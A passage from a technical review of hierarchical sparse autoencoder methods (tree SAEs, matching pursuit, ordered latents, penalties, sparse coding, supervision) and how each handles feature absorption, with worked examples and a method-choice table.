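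*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) changes its tree of latents during training. Each child latent has one assigned parent and fires only when that parent does. Each level, together with the levels above it, must reconstruct the input. At regular intervals, the method moves children that have stopped firing to parents with a large remaining error. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, the tree autoencoders matched Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and splitting and reconstructed activations better, but had more latents that never fired.

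Cao and colleagues found that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. One latent responded to time words such as "today" and "morning", and two of its apparent children covered narrower cases. A third apparent child fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", which have nothing to do with time, but the time latent was always weakly active on those words. Another latent looked like the parent of many unrelated latents because it fired on 20% of all tokens.

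They therefore train a probe for the child's concept and also require both latents' decoder directions to be similar to it. This condition removes unrelated pairs but does not detect partial absorption. A "capital" probe that points from the average activation without a capital to the average with one has a similarity of 0.69 to the city direction and 0.72 to the true capital direction. If the capital latent has absorbed half of the city direction, its similarity to the probe rises to 0.95. The score is the lower of the two similarities, so it stays at 0.69.

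### Matching pursuit

A standard encoder computes all activations at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects latents one after another:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest inner product with the residual, and use that inner product as its activation.
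3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the latent just selected. Costa and colleagues argue that this suits hierarchies in which concepts at different levels are perpendicular but siblings may be similar. Applying the algorithm to "Paris" shows which exact dictionaries it can use:

| λ | Squared error after one step | Squared error after two steps |
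|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 (true) | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| −1 (absorbed) | 0 | 0 |

The true and absorbed dictionaries are equally good with two steps, but the absorbed one is better with one. If the sources vary in strength, the true dictionary can be better with two steps as well. For example, when the capital source is half as strong as the city source, the absorbed dictionary has a squared error of about 0.06 after two steps, while the true one still has none. But when the true directions are not perpendicular, two steps with them no longer reconstruct "Paris" exactly, and the method again favours a perpendicular substitute.

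Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on 20 artificial concepts, nine of which were children of three parents. Standard and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided it, but their directions for siblings pointed away from one another, as the hedging calculation predicts. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarities between siblings, unless the siblings were very similar. The test favoured matching pursuit because the parents' directions were perpendicular to their children's by design.

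On four image models, the matching pursuit autoencoder explained more variance than other autoencoders at the same L0. An analyst can also add steps after training without increasing the error, whereas TopK autoencoders can get worse when k changes.

The results on language models are less favourable. In Cao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than TopK on both absorption and splitting. The one-step column of the table suggests one reason is that the first step favours the latent that best matches the whole activation, and a latent for "short" that includes the "starts with S" direction matches better than one without it.

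Costa and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying one kind of structure and do not claim it is a better autoencoder in general. They warn that it may be a poor fit when concepts are flat, entangled or categorical.

### Ordered latents and group penalties

Wang and colleagues extend the Matryoshka method by making every latent its own level. Some level then always separates a parent from its child, but every latent is also the last one in some level and may hedge there. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the order of the learned latents was more consistent across training runs than it was for Matryoshka autoencoders. The earliest latents were also more stable, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. A repeatable order makes latents easier to match between runs, but their directions could still be wrong.

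Another approach is to make general latents cheaper to activate. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the latents into five groups and halve the sparsity penalty from each group to the next. They report less absorption. For "Paris", if the city latent's penalty is r times the capital latent's, the best degree of absorption is

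μ = r/√(1 − r²)

as long as this is at most 1. For neighbouring groups, r is 1/2 and μ is 0.58. For the first and last groups, r is 1/16 and μ is 0.06. A cheaper parent therefore reduces absorption without removing it. If the parent ends up in the more expensive group, full absorption remains the cheapest solution.

### Penalties on similar directions

Some methods discourage latents from overlapping, but whether this affects absorption depends on the details. Muchane and colleagues penalise the inner product between one parent latent's encoder vector and another's decoder direction. Applied to a nested pair, this penalty is the same for every exact dictionary. The city latent's encoder vector is a_city + λa_capital and the capital latent's decoder direction is a_capital − λa_city, so their inner product is zero for every λ. In practice, the penalty mainly reduced the number of latents that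 never fired, and they are unsure whether it does anything more.

Nelson and colleagues push the decoder directions of latents that are likely to be active together closer to perpendicular. This can discourage partial absorption, but it may not affect a fully absorbed pair, because its latents are never active together.

Their results also show that changes other than the penalty can make runs more stable. Allowing negative activations raised the overlap between the active latents of two TopK runs on Pythia-160M from 0.40 to 0.63, and adding the penalty then lowered it to 0.53. A more powerful encoder with several steps made runs nearly identical on artificial data but lowered the overlap on Pythia to 0.38.

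### Sparse coding in place of the encoder

Choi and colleagues remove the learned encoder. For each input, an optimisation algorithm finds the activations that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty. Because the penalty makes the activations too small, a second step recalculates the nonzero ones without it. Training then updates the decoder and penalises very similar directions among latents that fired together.

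On artificial data, this method recovered the sources almost perfectly in all 16 settings, which differed in the number of sources and how unequal their frequencies were. On four real networks, the average similarity between the decoder directions of different runs was 0.84 and the correlation between their activations was 0.78, which were 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best competing result on each measure.

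Choi and colleagues also found that agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true sources, at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. But the sources in that experiment were active independently of one another. For nested concepts, the recalculation step can reconstruct "Paris" exactly with many values of λ, so the remaining error would not correct an absorbed direction.

One of their examples looks like splitting or absorption. In a narrow dictionary for CLIP, one latent responded to golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as wide, six latents covered features such as fur, tails and puppies. Each had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.75 to the original latent and about 0.5 to the other five. These similarities would be 0.71 and 0.50 if each of the six were the sum of a shared retriever direction and an equally strong direction of its own, with all of these directions perpendicular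 to one another. But the features may just have similar directions in the network, so the example is not clear evidence of splitting or absorption.

### Supervision with known concepts

If an analyst already knows which concepts each input contains, training does not have to discover which latents should be active. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept its own block of ten latents. The block is zero on inputs without the concept and has the same values on every input with it. Training thus learns one fixed vector per concept, which amounts to a linear regression of the activations on the labels.

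For "Lyon" and "Paris", this gives λ = 0 without assuming that the directions are perpendicular. The city block must contribute equally to both tokens, so the capital block must supply the difference between them. This requirement assumes that the network represents "city" equally strongly in capitals and other cities. If it represents "city" more strongly in capitals, the extra strength becomes part of the capital vector.

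El Harzli and colleagues tested the method on about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. By editing the representation of the prompt, they changed brown hair to blond in all of the more than 50 images they tried, though other details sometimes changed too. This test is relatively easy because swapping two hair colours uses only the difference between their vectors, which can be identified from the data even when the vectors themselves are subject to the shift described for colours and shapes.

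### What a low absorption score leaves open

Several of the methods above force or encourage a parent's latent to fire on its children's inputs, so a better absorption score may show only that the training worked. The dictionary with λ = 1 would also pass an absorption test, even though its capital direction is wrong.

The ablations described earlier show that the model uses the letter directions, but they don't show that a parent latent elsewhere in the same dictionary corresponds to anything the model uses.

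*HiPACE*, which also gave the earlier formula for families of children, makes a more informative comparison with false hierarchies. It uses some word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to fix a measure of the gap between parent and child directions, then applies that measure to other families. In Pythia-160M, the gap followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. None of 500 sets of families with randomised siblings gave an equally strong result. The dictionary's geometry therefore reflects real word families, but this test does not show that the network computes with them.

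One could test a method that builds in a hierarchy by training it on artificial data with independent sources and counting the parent–child pairs it produces. On a real network, one could remove the parent's contribution from a child's inputs and check whether the network loses the general concept but keeps the specific one.

### Choosing a method

Whether to build in a hierarchy depends first on whether the supposed child ever occurs without its parent. If it does, as "umbrella" does without "rain", varied supports can identify both directions, so a hierarchy is unnecessary and can even make the learned directions less accurate. A two-level Matryoshka autoencoder would tilt the rain latent by about 0.12 towards "umbrella", although an ordinary dictionary with two latents and a weak penalty could learn both directions almost exactly.

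| Situation | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nested concepts without labels | Matryoshka, or a tree if each child has one parent | Hedging, and child directions that are perpendicular only because of the method |
| Nested concepts with reliable labels | Supervision | Differences in the parent's strength become part of the child's direction |
| Nested concepts with perpendicular levels and varying strengths | Matching pursuit, mainly for image models | Absorption, especially in language models |
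| Correlated concepts that also occur separately | Sparse coding, or an ordinary dictionary with enough latents and a high enough L0 | Composite latents for common combinations |
| Only repeatability matters | Sparse coding, or ordered latents if the order matters most | Every run may learn the same wrong directions |
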